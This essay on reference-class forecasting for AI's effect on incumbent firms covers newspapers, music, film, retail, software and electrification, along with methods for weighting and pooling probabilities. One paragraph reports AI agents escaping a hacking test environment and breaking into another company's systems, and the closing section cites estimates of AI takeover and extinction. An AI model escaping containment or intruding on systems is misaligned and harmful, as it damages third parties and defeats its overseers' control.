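To get a usable rate for AI, someone could list every company that held at least a tenth of its market in November 2022, in industries that sell text, software, teaching or customer service. If they made the list now, before most of the outcomes are known, they could calculate a ten-year rate at the end of 2032.

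## Which historical comparisons fit AI

Nobody can calculate AI's ten-year bankruptcy rate before the end of 2032. Until then, forecasters have to use a rate from older technologies, and the rates for the four industries covered so far are quite different.

| Industry | Revenue loss, after inflation | Survival | Restructuring | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 58% of advertising revenue by 2010, and more since | About 61% of local papers over 20 years | Several large chains went bankrupt | 5 years |
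| Recorded music | 59% | 5 of 5 large companies | 5 of 5, none through bankruptcy | Less than 1 year |
| Photographic film | 59% at Kodak by 2010; over 90% of demand for film | 4 of 4 large companies | 4 of 4, one through bankruptcy | 7 years |
| Retail | 70% at department stores; no lasting fall in retail as a whole | 10 of the 10 largest companies | 3 of 10 went bankrupt | 4 years at department stores |

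The survival column is little help in distinguishing the industries, because almost every large company survived, if only as part of the company that bought it. The rate for newspapers is lower partly because that row includes individual papers, many of them small weeklies. Revenue losses are also more alike than the industries' reputations suggest. Newspaper advertising, record companies, Kodak and department stores all lost between 58% and 70% of their revenue. But most of these are the worst-hit parts of their industries, and Fujifilm and Walmart are bigger now than before the change.

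### Why the outcomes differed

Retail differs most from the other three, mainly because most goods still need physical delivery. Outcomes also differ within retail, where bookshops have lost about two thirds of their real revenue since 2007 while grocers have lost little to online sellers.

The share of revenue that the new technology replaces directly is a poorer guide to how much incumbents will lose. Classified ads brought in about a third of newspapers' revenue in 2000, while film and related products brought in 72% of Kodak's. By 2010 newspapers had lost about 51% of their revenue and Kodak 59%, a much smaller gap. Newspapers had also lost display advertising, partly because they had fewer readers.

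Complementary assets explain incumbents' recoveries better than their declines. Record companies' revenue fell for 15 years despite their copyrights, but those copyrights later gave them a large share of streaming income. Newspapers owned nothing that Craigslist needed, and their revenue has not recovered.

Incumbents in all four industries could adopt the new technology, but adopting it helped only those that could earn money from it or afford to wait until they did. Kodak led the American market for digital cameras in 2005 and went bankrupt seven years later. Walmart took more than 20 years to report a quarterly profit from selling online, and profits from its stores funded the online business until then.

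The older cases offer little evidence on law and trust, apart from the franchise rules that kept car sales offline. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thinks law and trust will matter more for AI. In *The AI Disruption* (2026), he expects software to be hit early because its products follow logical rules and few regulations protect it. In banking and law, much of the work exists to satisfy a legal requirement. For example, companies pay banks for a "fairness opinion" on the price of a merger, mainly as a defence against later lawsuits. Damodaran doubts that a Delaware court would accept one from an AI system. He admits that hindsight may have influenced his choice of factors.

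Hindsight is a problem for all five features because four industries are too few to test them. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was present in each industry, the chance that a particular feature would match a yes-or-no outcome in all four, or be the opposite of it in all four, would be 2 in 16, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 49% (1 − 0.875⁵). A pattern that fits all four industries is therefore weak evidence of a cause. The features are more useful for deciding which past cases resemble a new one.

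### A test for a reference class

That decision should come before anyone looks up how the past cases ended, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons for leaving out the awkward ones. A defensible class meets four conditions:

1. The new technology takes revenue from incumbents by the same mechanism in every case, including the one to forecast.
2. The forecaster chose the cases by something visible when the technology arrived, such as market share.
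3. Every case has the same outcome measure and the same time span.
4. There are enough cases to give a useful range.

A forecaster can check whether two cases share a mechanism by writing down who stops paying, for what, and why. Advertisers stopped paying for classifieds because a website ran them for free, and students stopped paying Chegg for answers because AI provided them for free. Salesforce doesn't fit this pattern, because its customers might keep its software but pay for fewer users.

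The second condition applies to industries as well as companies. The table includes film makers and retailers because of their size, but people discuss film and newspapers because those industries did badly. The four industries can show what happens to companies once a technology hits their main product, but not how often that happens.

For the fourth condition, the approximate number of cases needed is

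n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / w²

where p is the expected rate and w is the acceptable error in either direction. If the rate is near 30%, an error of 20 percentage points requires about 20 cases, and an error of 10 points requires about 81. These must be independent, which companies in one industry are not. If r is the correlation between any two companies' outcomes, n companies are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

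independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the ten retailers are worth about 3.6.

The table applies the last three conditions to the classes described so far. The mechanism depends on which AI target the forecast is about.

| Class | Chosen without regard to outcome | Outcome and time span | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspapers of 2005 | Yes | Net loss of titles, 20 years | 8,891, one industry |
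| Large record companies of 1999 | Yes | Revenue and survival, 26 years | 5 |
| Large film makers of 2000 | Yes | Bankruptcy, about 25 years | 4 |
| Ten largest retailers of 1995 | Yes | Bankruptcy, 31 years | 10 |
| Christensen and Raynor's examples | No | "Floundering", no fixed span | 77 |
| Fortune 500 of 1995 | Yes | Bankruptcy, 25 years | 500 |
| World's 1,000 largest companies | Yes, but only those that lasted | Loss of sales, 5 or 10 years | 41,645 overlapping periods |

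The largest reference classes cover many industries, so most of the companies in them never faced anything like AI. Every class with a clear mechanism is either small or limited to one industry. Local newspapers are the only one of these with thousands of cases, and they all faced the same recession.

### Homework help

Newspapers match homework help well on price and delivery. In both cases, a free website replaced something customers had paid for, without needing the incumbent's permission. Napster was free too, but its users copied the record companies' own songs, while a chatbot doesn't need Chegg's answers. The music industry's later recovery is therefore a poor precedent for Chegg.

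The 61% survival rate for local newspapers over 20 years is probably too high an estimate for a company that depends on one product as much as Chegg did. Classified ads were about a third of newspapers' revenue, while the subscriptions that compete with ChatGPT were about 86% of Chegg's when ChatGPT came out.

A better class would contain publishers of paid reference works that had to compete with free digital substitutes. A researcher could list every publisher with at least 10% of the market for printed encyclopedias, dictionaries, phone directories, road atlases or travel guides in 1995, and look up which had gone bankrupt by 2010. These five markets might yield 20 or 30 companies. Starting with the famous failures instead would bias the sample toward companies that failed.

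### Enterprise software and earlier platform shifts

Enterprise software has been through several technology shifts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse*, describes a "stubborn historical pattern" in which such shifts tend to enrich the incumbents that adapt. Long contracts and switching costs give incumbents time to adapt.

The best data for this position come from *When a platform shift reshapes the technology landscape, who wins?*, an analysis of 262 listed software companies by Sinofsky's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It covers the move from software on customers' own computers to software rented over the internet. Between 2003 and early 2023, incumbents' yearly revenue grew from $99 billion to $323 billion, roughly double after inflation. Newcomers' revenue went from nothing to about $264 billion, or 45% of the market. Both groups gained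 because the market grew almost sixfold.

Part of the incumbents' success comes from how a16z defines an incumbent, which is a company whose shares were already trading when the Nasdaq stock index hit bottom after the dot-com crash. Amazon went public in 1997, so it counts as an incumbent, although it didn't sell cloud computing until 2006. Google went public in 2004, so it counts as a newcomer. The three largest cloud platforms together had revenue of $173 billion, and judging by their market shares, about $88 billion of it was Amazon's. Counting Amazon as a newcomer lowers the incumbents' share of the market from 55% to 40%, and their real growth over 20 years from about 100% to about 45%.

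Total revenue also cannot show how many incumbents failed. Siebel, which led the market for customer-management software, released an internet version more than three years after Salesforce did. Oracle bought Siebel in 2006, and any Siebel revenue that Oracle kept counts towards the incumbents' total. The venture capital firm a16z lists five contests between an old product and a new one, including Siebel against Salesforce, but these are famous cases rather than a representative sample. Two of the supposed losers, SAP and Adobe, are still far larger than the rivals a16z lists for them. The firm concedes that nobody can derive a general law from a single shift.

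A second argument for the incumbents is that AI agents need the data incumbents hold. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques, 2026) argues that an agent closing a sale has to look up the customer's history, which is already in Salesforce. Sales of Salesforce's own agents grew from a rate of $100 million a year to $1.5 billion a year within 18 months of launch, although that is still only about 3% of the company's revenue.

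Their other main example is Booking Holdings, which owns the hotel site Booking.com. The company handles payment on about three quarters of its bookings and sorts out disputes and late cancellations. Google says it doesn't intend to become a travel agency, and OpenAI withdrew its in-chat checkout this spring after a bad launch. So far, fewer than 1% of Booking's room nights have come from chatbots.

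Sonnenfeld and colleagues chose these companies to illustrate their case, and they accept that many other technology companies look vulnerable. An asset protects a company only if rivals cannot do the job without it, so owning a lot of data isn't enough, as Chegg's archive of 135 million questions and answers showed. A customer's sales records are harder to do without than worked answers to textbook problems, but the customer owns them and may be able to move them. Buyers are also using their bargaining power. Lichtenberg reports that technology managers have been renegotiating contracts and threatening to replace software that lacks good AI features.

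Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects incentives to hold incumbents back. His *Autonomy and Innovation* (2026) starts from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills and differ only in their intentions and incentives. In his example, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An OpenAI employee said afterwards that fully automated attack was now possible but that nobody had shown the same for defence. Thompson thinks incentives favour attack, and he expects the same dynamic to limit incumbents and help start-ups in the long run.

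The analogy makes sense if incumbents, like defenders, have something to lose. Suppose a customer pays a software company $100 a month for each of its 1,000 support staff. An AI agent that costs $30,000 a month would let the customer manage with 600 staff. The table shows the software company's monthly revenue from this customer.

| | No rival sells an agent | A start-up offers one |
|---|---|---|
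| The company sells only its old software | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| The company also sells its own agent | $90,000 | $90,000, if the customer chooses it |

As long as there is no rival, selling the agent costs the company $10,000 a month. Once a start-up offers one, the company will lose the 400 licences anyway and does better by competing. It therefore has a strong incentive to wait, but only until a serious rival arrives. Igami's study of disk drives found that this kind of conflict between old and new products explained more than half of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. Thompson can be right about software only if start-ups win customers before the incumbents respond, and many incumbents were selling AI products within months of ChatGPT's release.

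Incumbents may also have to choose who gets their computing power. On a podcast described in 凤凰网's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sinofsky said that one large company puts paying customers first, which leaves the teams developing its own products in an "AI famine". His colleague Martin Casado added that start-ups can now raise enough money to compete with large companies on equal terms. Both work for a firm that invests in start-ups.

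Thompson's earlier writing gives a second, organisational reason. According to Thoresson's (2025) summary in *AI's Uneven Arrival*, agents in an established company have to take over from people whose knowledge nobody has written down. New companies can design their work around agents from the start. But Thompson has also described incumbents that did well in an earlier shift. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* describes how Google kept its search profits when smartphones arrived.

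The shift to cloud software is the closest match if the threat to enterprise software is newcomers selling better versions of familiar products. Newcomers took about 48% of application revenue and 40% of infrastructure revenue in that shift, so application makers probably face more risk. The cloud shift is a poor match if AI lets customers employ fewer people or write their own software, because renting software over the internet did neither. A forecaster worried about those threats could take every company that held a tenth of the market for some category of business software in 2000 and record its largest fall in revenue over ten years. That would settle which companies to include and what to measure, but the threats those companies faced would still only partly resemble the ones from AI.

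### Call centres and electrification

A call centre operator loses revenue when its clients automate work they used to pay it to do. None of the four industries lost revenue in quite this way. Typesetters, payroll bureaus and telephone answering services faced clients who could bring the work in-house with a machine, so they would make a better reference class for predicting whether the operators survive. How fast the clients automate depends on how fast they can reorganise.

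In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but their central point is that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI has effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but trials on patients still take years. They add that such delays can be shortened, for example by reforming how regulators test drugs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor named electricity and the internet as transformative technologies that were still "normal".

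Electricity is the standard example of a slow transition, largely because of the economic historian Paul David, who studied why factories took decades to benefit from it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. One steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

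American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the next stage, which engineers called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts overhead, so they could move into lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one section without stopping the others. Electric motors supplied just over half of factories' mechanical power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. According to figures that Devine reproduces, manufacturing output per hour of work rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% in the next ten years.

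David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay in factory electrification to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth replacing. Suppose a steam-powered factory is already paid for and costs $10 per item to run. A new electric factory would cost $11 per item, $7 to run and $4 to build, so the owner keeps the old one. Someone with no factory would choose the electric one, since a new steam-powered factory would cost $14 per item, but could not yet undercut the owner. If cheaper electricity then cuts the electric factory's running costs to $5 per item, the newcomer can produce for $9, and the old factory has to close or convert.

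The gains also depended on other causes. Electricity prices fell sharply after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration made labor more expensive. When the gains came, they were broad, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of 14 industry groups.

This account suggests that companies will see modest results from AI while they add it to existing procedures, and larger ones after they redesign the work. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, draws this parallel. But a company can rent an AI model by the month without putting up a building, so the equivalent of the $4 is mostly the cost of reorganising and retraining. AI will therefore probably take less than the 45 years that passed between the first electric factory motors and the high share of 1929.

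Customer support may also change sooner than most office work. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs found a meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity only in customer support and software development. The small decline in call centre jobs since 2023 is consistent with this, but it is also consistent with slow adoption elsewhere.

Electrification is a weak reference class for forecasting whether incumbents survive. The factories David studied used electricity and went on selling cloth or shoes. Electricity replaced the products of steam-engine makers and gas-lighting companies, whose bankruptcies aren't part of the history of factory productivity. Electrification can help estimate how quickly a bank will automate its customer service, but forecasting what happens to the call centre operator that loses the contract requires a different class. It hardly helps estimate even how quickly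 Chegg could lose customers, since a student can switch to a chatbot without reorganising anything.

### Is AI too different from earlier technologies?

Some people reject all these comparisons, arguing that AI improves faster than earlier technologies did, affects every sector at once, and may replace the workers who would otherwise help a company adapt. Each claim has some support, but they change a forecast in different ways.

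Faster improvement mainly affects timing. Of the 19 film makers, record companies and retailers, four went bankrupt, after about 7, 18, 23 and 25 years. The table gives the ten-year rate if the same events happened faster.

| Speed compared with the older cases | Bankrupt within 10 years | Ten-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Kmart | 5% |
| Twice as fast | Kmart and Kodak | 11% |
| Three times as fast | Kmart, Kodak, Sears and JCPenney | 21% |

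The ten-year rate quadruples, so a forecaster who expects AI to move fast should give the old lags much less weight. But even at ten times the speed, the rate stays at 21%, because only four companies went bankrupt. A forecaster who predicts that most incumbents will fail needs a separate reason to think AI will do more damage, not just faster damage.

AI is not the first technology to spread across most sectors, as the 13 groups of industries in the 1920s show. Breadth still matters because it links the outcomes of companies that would otherwise have little in common. Suppose 100 companies each have a 20% chance of going bankrupt. The expected number of bankruptcies is 20, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is 4, so the number will probably be between 12 and 28. If the correlation between any two companies is 0.2, the standard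 deviation is about 18, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to more than half. A bank that lends to all 100 companies therefore faces much more risk when their outcomes are correlated.

A technology's breadth can also raise the risk for a single company by leaving it fewer unaffected markets to move into. Fujifilm moved into healthcare and screen materials, which digital cameras did not threaten. Chegg moved from homework help to job training, where it also competes with AI.

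The claim about workers is the most serious challenge to the electrification comparison. Factories changed slowly because engineers and managers had to work out new layouts and persuade owners to pay for them. If AI can both do a company's work and redesign it, this process would take less time. Kapoor and colleagues think this is some way off, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Reorganising a company is also open-ended, but better models could close the gap. Even then, it's unclear who would benefit, since the same AI would help incumbents rebuild their products and help start-ups copy them.

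In February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research publisher, described a scenario in which AI quickly replaces white-collar workers in many industries. In the scenario, American unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by almost 40% by mid-2028. Damodaran considers this possible but not plausible, partly because no earlier disruption unfolded without delays. He also objects that a scenario is of little use without some indication of its likelihood.

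The claim that AI is unprecedented is a good reason to widen the forecast range and rely less on past lags, but it doesn't produce a probability either. A forecaster who discards the base rates still has to choose a number and has nothing to check it against. At least 8% of the 1995 Fortune 500 went bankrupt in 25 years. A forecast that 80% of large software companies will do so in ten years may be right, but it is ten times that share in less than half the time, and the forecaster has to justify the whole difference with details about AI.

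## How to combine reference classes that disagree

Several reference classes may pass the test for a defensible class and still give different rates. A large software company, for example, partly resembles the makers of goods that became digital, partly resembles retailers, and also belongs to the class of large companies. To get one forecast from these three classes, the forecaster has to decide how much weight each deserves, how to average their rates, and how to revise the result as the company publishes its accounts.

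### Do structured analogies work?

Forecasters often use analogies, but usually without any system. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a more systematic procedure. An expert lists similar past situations, rates how similar each is to the new one, and matches each past outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator then uses these answers to derive a forecast.

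Experts predicted the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Those who forecast in their own way were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts didn't help.

The gap between 32% and 46% is better evidence than the 60%, which comes only from experts who knew two similar cases. Those experts may forecast better by any method, or may have had more familiar conflicts to predict. The test was also small, however many experts took part, because it covered only eight conflicts.

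The result transfers only partly to rare technological shocks. Disputes are common enough for an expert to have seen several similar ones, but very few people have worked in two industries while a new technology was destroying each one's main product. The experts also chose between a few decisions, and a procedure that picks the right option more often may still be poor at estimating whether a rare outcome has a 5% or a 20% chance.

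### Similarity weights

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) compared ways of using analogies in two business settings. Among private-equity investors, who buy companies to resell them, a reference class worked better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment in which such investors expected a median return of about 50% on one of their current investments. They then filled in a table of comparable investments and saw that their estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones.

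The other setting was film revenue, where Lovallo and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to the cases most like the new one:

forecast = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose three earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $250 million, and people rate their similarity to the new film as 8, 5 and 2. Weighting each film's revenue by its similarity gives a forecast of $88 million, while a plain average would give $130 million.

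*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) reports results for forecasts of 19 widely released films. Ordinary cinemagoers rated how similar each film was to earlier ones, using a short summary of its plot, stars and other main features. The resulting forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. Studios seem to use far fewer comparisons. According to the McKinsey article, the head of a major studio said he typically used one earlier film, and at most two.

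Films suit the method because there are many of them and nobody knows the new film's revenue when rating it. Past industries are few, and anyone who rates Kodak's similarity to a software company knows that Kodak went bankrupt, so a pessimist may rate the two as more similar. A forecaster could reduce this bias by describing each old industry as it looked when the new technology arrived, without names or outcomes, and asking people with no stake in the forecast to rate the similarity.

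A single vivid analogy can also be badly wrong. Courtney and colleagues wrote that free online courses were disrupting colleges, and that colleges were looking for lessons in the break-up of the music album. Record companies lost 59% of their real revenue. But thirteen years after they wrote this, Coursera and Udemy together sell about $1.5 billion of courses a year, which is tiny compared with the income of American colleges.

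### Tests on company sales

Much larger tests exist for ordinary company sales. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) used data on 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company and year, it selected earlier companies that resembled that company in one respect, such as size, and used their later sales growth as the forecast. It used only outcomes that a forecaster could have known at the time.

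Each forecast was a distribution of growth rates, so the researchers checked where the company's actual growth fell within it. If the classes are good, 10% of companies should fall below the 10th percentile of their class, 25% below the 25th, and so on. The table shows the average error in these shares across nine percentiles, in percentage points.

| How the class was chosen | One-year forecasts | Ten-year forecasts |
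|---|---|---|
| Change in operating margin over the past six years | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Size, measured by sales | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Broad industry | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Narrow industry | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Classes based on operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) did best, probably because margin reflects how much competition a company faces. Classes based on industry, the usual choice in company valuation, did worst. A software company with shrinking margins may therefore have more in common with other companies whose margins are shrinking than with other software companies.

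Margins also affect how uncertain the forecast should be. In an example for 2018, companies whose margins had fallen by 2.7 percentage points a year grew by a median of 1.5% a year over the next ten years, compared with 2.7% for companies whose margins had not changed. Growth rates also varied more among the companies with falling margins, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points instead of 6.0, so large losses were more common.

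Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, matched companies on several features at once and improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead he forecast. He required at least 20 cases in every class. In a similar study of company profits, *forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors*, forecasts were most accurate with 90 similar cases for each company, but no forecaster has 90 upended industries to compare.

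These tests are strong evidence for large classes with consistent measurements, but they provide little evidence about rare shocks. The ten-year test leaves out the 52% of companies that no longer had sales figures by then, including many that failed. The method also assumes a stable relationship between margins and growth, which a new technology could change. Because the errors are averaged over all companies, a class could score well while being badly wrong about the few that faced such a technology.

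### A worked example

Suppose someone wants the probability that a large software company will lose at least half its inflation-adjusted revenue within ten years. The rates and weights in the table are illustrative.

| Reference class | Chance of losing half | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that became digital | 50% | 0.2 | 10.0% |
| Large companies in general | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
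| Retail | 15% | 0.3 | 4.5% |
| Combined | | 1.0 | 17% |

Each weight is the forecaster's probability that the class is the right guide to this company. Large companies in general get half the weight because the forecaster thinks big software companies will most likely absorb AI as they have absorbed earlier changes. More than half of the combined 17% comes from the digital goods, despite their low weight.

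We can check the 5% against data. Losing half of revenue in ten years means an average fall of 6.7% a year. In the figures from Mauboussin and colleagues, between 1.3% and 4.5% of the world's most valuable companies shrank at least that fast. Theising and colleagues report that, among American companies in the same size class as the manufacturer 3M, 4.9% shrank by more than 10% a year over ten years and 14.5% by more than 5% a year, so the share that halved is between those two figures.

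The two sources differ partly because one selects companies by market value and the other by sales, and investors put a low value on companies they expect to shrink. Five per cent may therefore be too low for a company whose shares have already fallen. Using 10% instead would raise the combined forecast from 17% to 19.5%.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The 17% is a weighted average of probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 5% chance has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

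combined log-odds = w₁ × ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ × ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

The three classes have log-odds of 0, −2.94 and −1.73. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is −1.99, which converts back to a probability of 12%.

The choice between 17% and 12% depends on where the numbers come from. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard argument for averaging probabilities. If several models could be right, the overall probability is the average of their forecasts, each weighted by the probability that its model is the correct one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes the same case for someone who believes one source is roughly right but doesn't know which.

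The essay also shows that averaging log-odds can give inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every event about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense when several people have answered the same question and some know more than others. One reader of the essay objected with a lottery example in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while averaging the log-odds gives about one in 20 million. Another reader simulated forecasters who had followed the same stream of news for different lengths of time,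 and averaging log-odds did better there too. That reader also noted that averaging log-odds consistently beats averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting website Metaculus.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that forecasts each question five times. The paper supports plain averaging with a short proof that the squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. In the software example, if the company does not lose half its revenue, the squared error of the 17% forecast is 0.17², or 0.029, while the weighted average squared error of the three separate forecasts is 0.058. The system's developers still preferred averaging log-odds for one set of questions because it worked better in practice.

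The two rules differ most when one probability is close to zero. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while logarithmic pooling gives a sharper forecast and is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the rate for large companies were 0.1% instead of 5%, the average probability would fall only from 17% to 15%, but the log-odds result would fall from 12% to 2%. A rate of exactly zero would make the log-odds result zero regardless of the other classes. Real classes can have a rate of zero, since none of the five large record companies went bankrupt.

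A third rule, known as Dempster's rule, treats the classes as independent evidence and multiplies their odds. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* derives it for classes that hardly overlap. Starting from an even chance, multiplying the three odds gives a probability of 0.9%, lower than any of the three rates. If the forecaster instead starts from the 5% rate for large companies and adjusts it using the other two classes as evidence, the result is 77%. Neither answer is sensible, because the software company's resemblance to retailers and its resemblance to makers of digital goods are not independent facts.

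Averaging the probabilities is usually the better choice for reference classes, because the classes are competing answers to which past cases the company resembles, and the forecaster doesn't know which is right. The rest of the example therefore uses 17%.

### Updating the weights

New evidence should increase the weight of the classes in which that evidence was common. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

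new weight = old weight × likelihood / total of (old weight × likelihood) for all classes

The likelihood is the share of companies in the class for which the same thing happened. The table shows how two possible pieces of news would each change the original weights. The likelihoods are again illustrative.

| Reference class | Old weight | Likelihood of growth after three years | New weight | Likelihood of a 40% fall in one year | New weight |
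|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that became digital | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Large companies in general | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Retail | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chance of losing half | 17% | | 15% | | 41% |

Three years of growth lower the forecast by only two percentage points, because many companies that later lost most of their revenue were also growing at that stage. The lag before decline was about five years for newspapers and seven for film. For the same reason, Salesforce's recent growth is only weak evidence against a similar decline.

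A 40% fall in one year is much more informative because, in this example, it is 20 times as common among makers of goods that became digital as among large companies in general. A forecaster who sees one becomes fairly sure which class applies.

The calculation changes only the weights and keeps the probabilities within each class at 50%, 5% and 15%. This shortcut is reasonable for mild news but works poorly for a crash. With fixed rates, the forecast cannot exceed 50%, even for a company like Chegg that has already lost more than three quarters of its revenue. A company whose revenue has fallen by 40% needs to lose only a sixth of what remains to reach half. If its chance of doing so is 90% in the digital class, 50% among large companies and 60% in retail, the combined forecast is 83% instead of 41%.

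Good news has a similar but smaller effect. After three years of growth, the company has less time left to lose half its revenue, so 15% is probably a little too high.

### Small classes

A rate from a handful of cases is often far from the true one. Of the four industries in this history, newspapers, recorded music and film each lost more than half their real revenue, while retail as a whole did not. That is three out of four, or 75%, but few people would bet at those odds on the next industry. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls the rate from a small class towards a more general one:

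adjusted rate = (failures + k × general rate) / (cases + k)

Here k is the number of cases the general rate counts as. If the general rate is 20% and counts as ten cases, a class with 3 failures in 4 cases has an adjusted rate of (3 + 2) / (4 + 10), or 36%. With 300 failures in 400 cases, the same calculation would give 74%, because ten added cases have little effect on a class that large.

The choice of k matters. If the general rate counts as only two cases, the result is 57%, and if it counts as 40, the result is 25%. A forecaster can choose k by asking how much the true rates of different classes vary. In the usual statistical model, the standard deviation of these rates is

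√(general rate × (1 − general rate) / (k + 1))

With a general rate of 20%, k = 10 implies that the true rates of different classes typically differ from 20% by about 12 percentage points. Someone who thinks industries differ more than that should use a smaller k.

The table shrinks the bankruptcy rates of the company classes in the earlier sections toward a general rate. The general rate is 8%, the share of the 1995 Fortune 500 that went bankrupt in 25 years, and it counts as ten cases. The periods vary slightly, from about 25 to 31 years.

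| Class | Bankruptcies | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large record companies of 1999 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 5% |
| Large film makers of 2000 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 13% |
| Ten largest retailers of 1995 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 19% |
| Department and discount stores among them | 3 of 5 | 60% | 25% |

The raw rates range from 0% to 60%, and the adjusted rates from 5% to 25%. Much of the apparent difference between these industries could be due to chance. Shrinkage also removes the 0% rate, which would have made a log-odds average useless.

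A forecaster who adjusts a class's rate towards the rate for large companies should not also give large companies a big weight when combining the classes, because that uses the same data twice. In the worked example, the 50% for digital goods must therefore be either unadjusted or adjusted towards something other than the rate for large companies in general.

### Why four digitised industries are not four independent cases

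Shrinkage assumes that the cases are independent, but newspapers, music, film and retail all changed largely because cheap computers and internet connections let customers get products in digital form or order them online. All four industries were dealing with this change during the 2008 recession, and some companies competed in several of them. Amazon sold books, CDs and household goods, and Apple sold songs before its phones replaced many cameras.

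If broadband had spread more slowly, or if the recession had been milder, all four industries would probably have lost less. The four cases are therefore closer to one large event than to four separate trials. The formula for correlated companies in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the correlation between industries is 0.5, four cases count as 1.6 independent ones. Three failures in four then become 1.2 failures in 1.6 cases, and the adjusted rate falls from 36% to 28%.

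Dependence between classes also affects how to weight them. Suppose a forecaster lists newspapers, music and film as separate classes, each with a 50% rate, alongside retail and large companies, and gives all five equal weight. The combined forecast is 34%. If the forecaster instead merges the first three into one class of digital goods and gives the three resulting classes equal weight, the forecast is 23%. The 11-point difference comes from splitting one event into three classes, which adds no evidence.

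The four industries are still relevant because they are the best-documented cases of technologies that took revenue from incumbents across a whole market. But they all depended on the same general-purpose technology, so they can't show how the outcome varies from one such technology to another.

### Weighted classes in practice

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried this approach on a much harder question, the chance that AI with superhuman general abilities would cause human extinction. No such event has happened, so he collected dozens of loosely similar ones and grouped them into classes. The table gives his weighted average for each class over 50 years.

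| Reference class | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| A newly dominant species drives others to extinction | 6.7% |
| A threatening invention causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| A product turns out to have a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far, judged by their worst incidents | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and supernovas | 0.005% |

By default, he gave all classes equal weight. He then reduced the weight of those that were largely redundant and occasionally raised the weight of one that seemed especially relevant. He gave the most weight to the effect of new species on existing ones, followed by known extinction threats.

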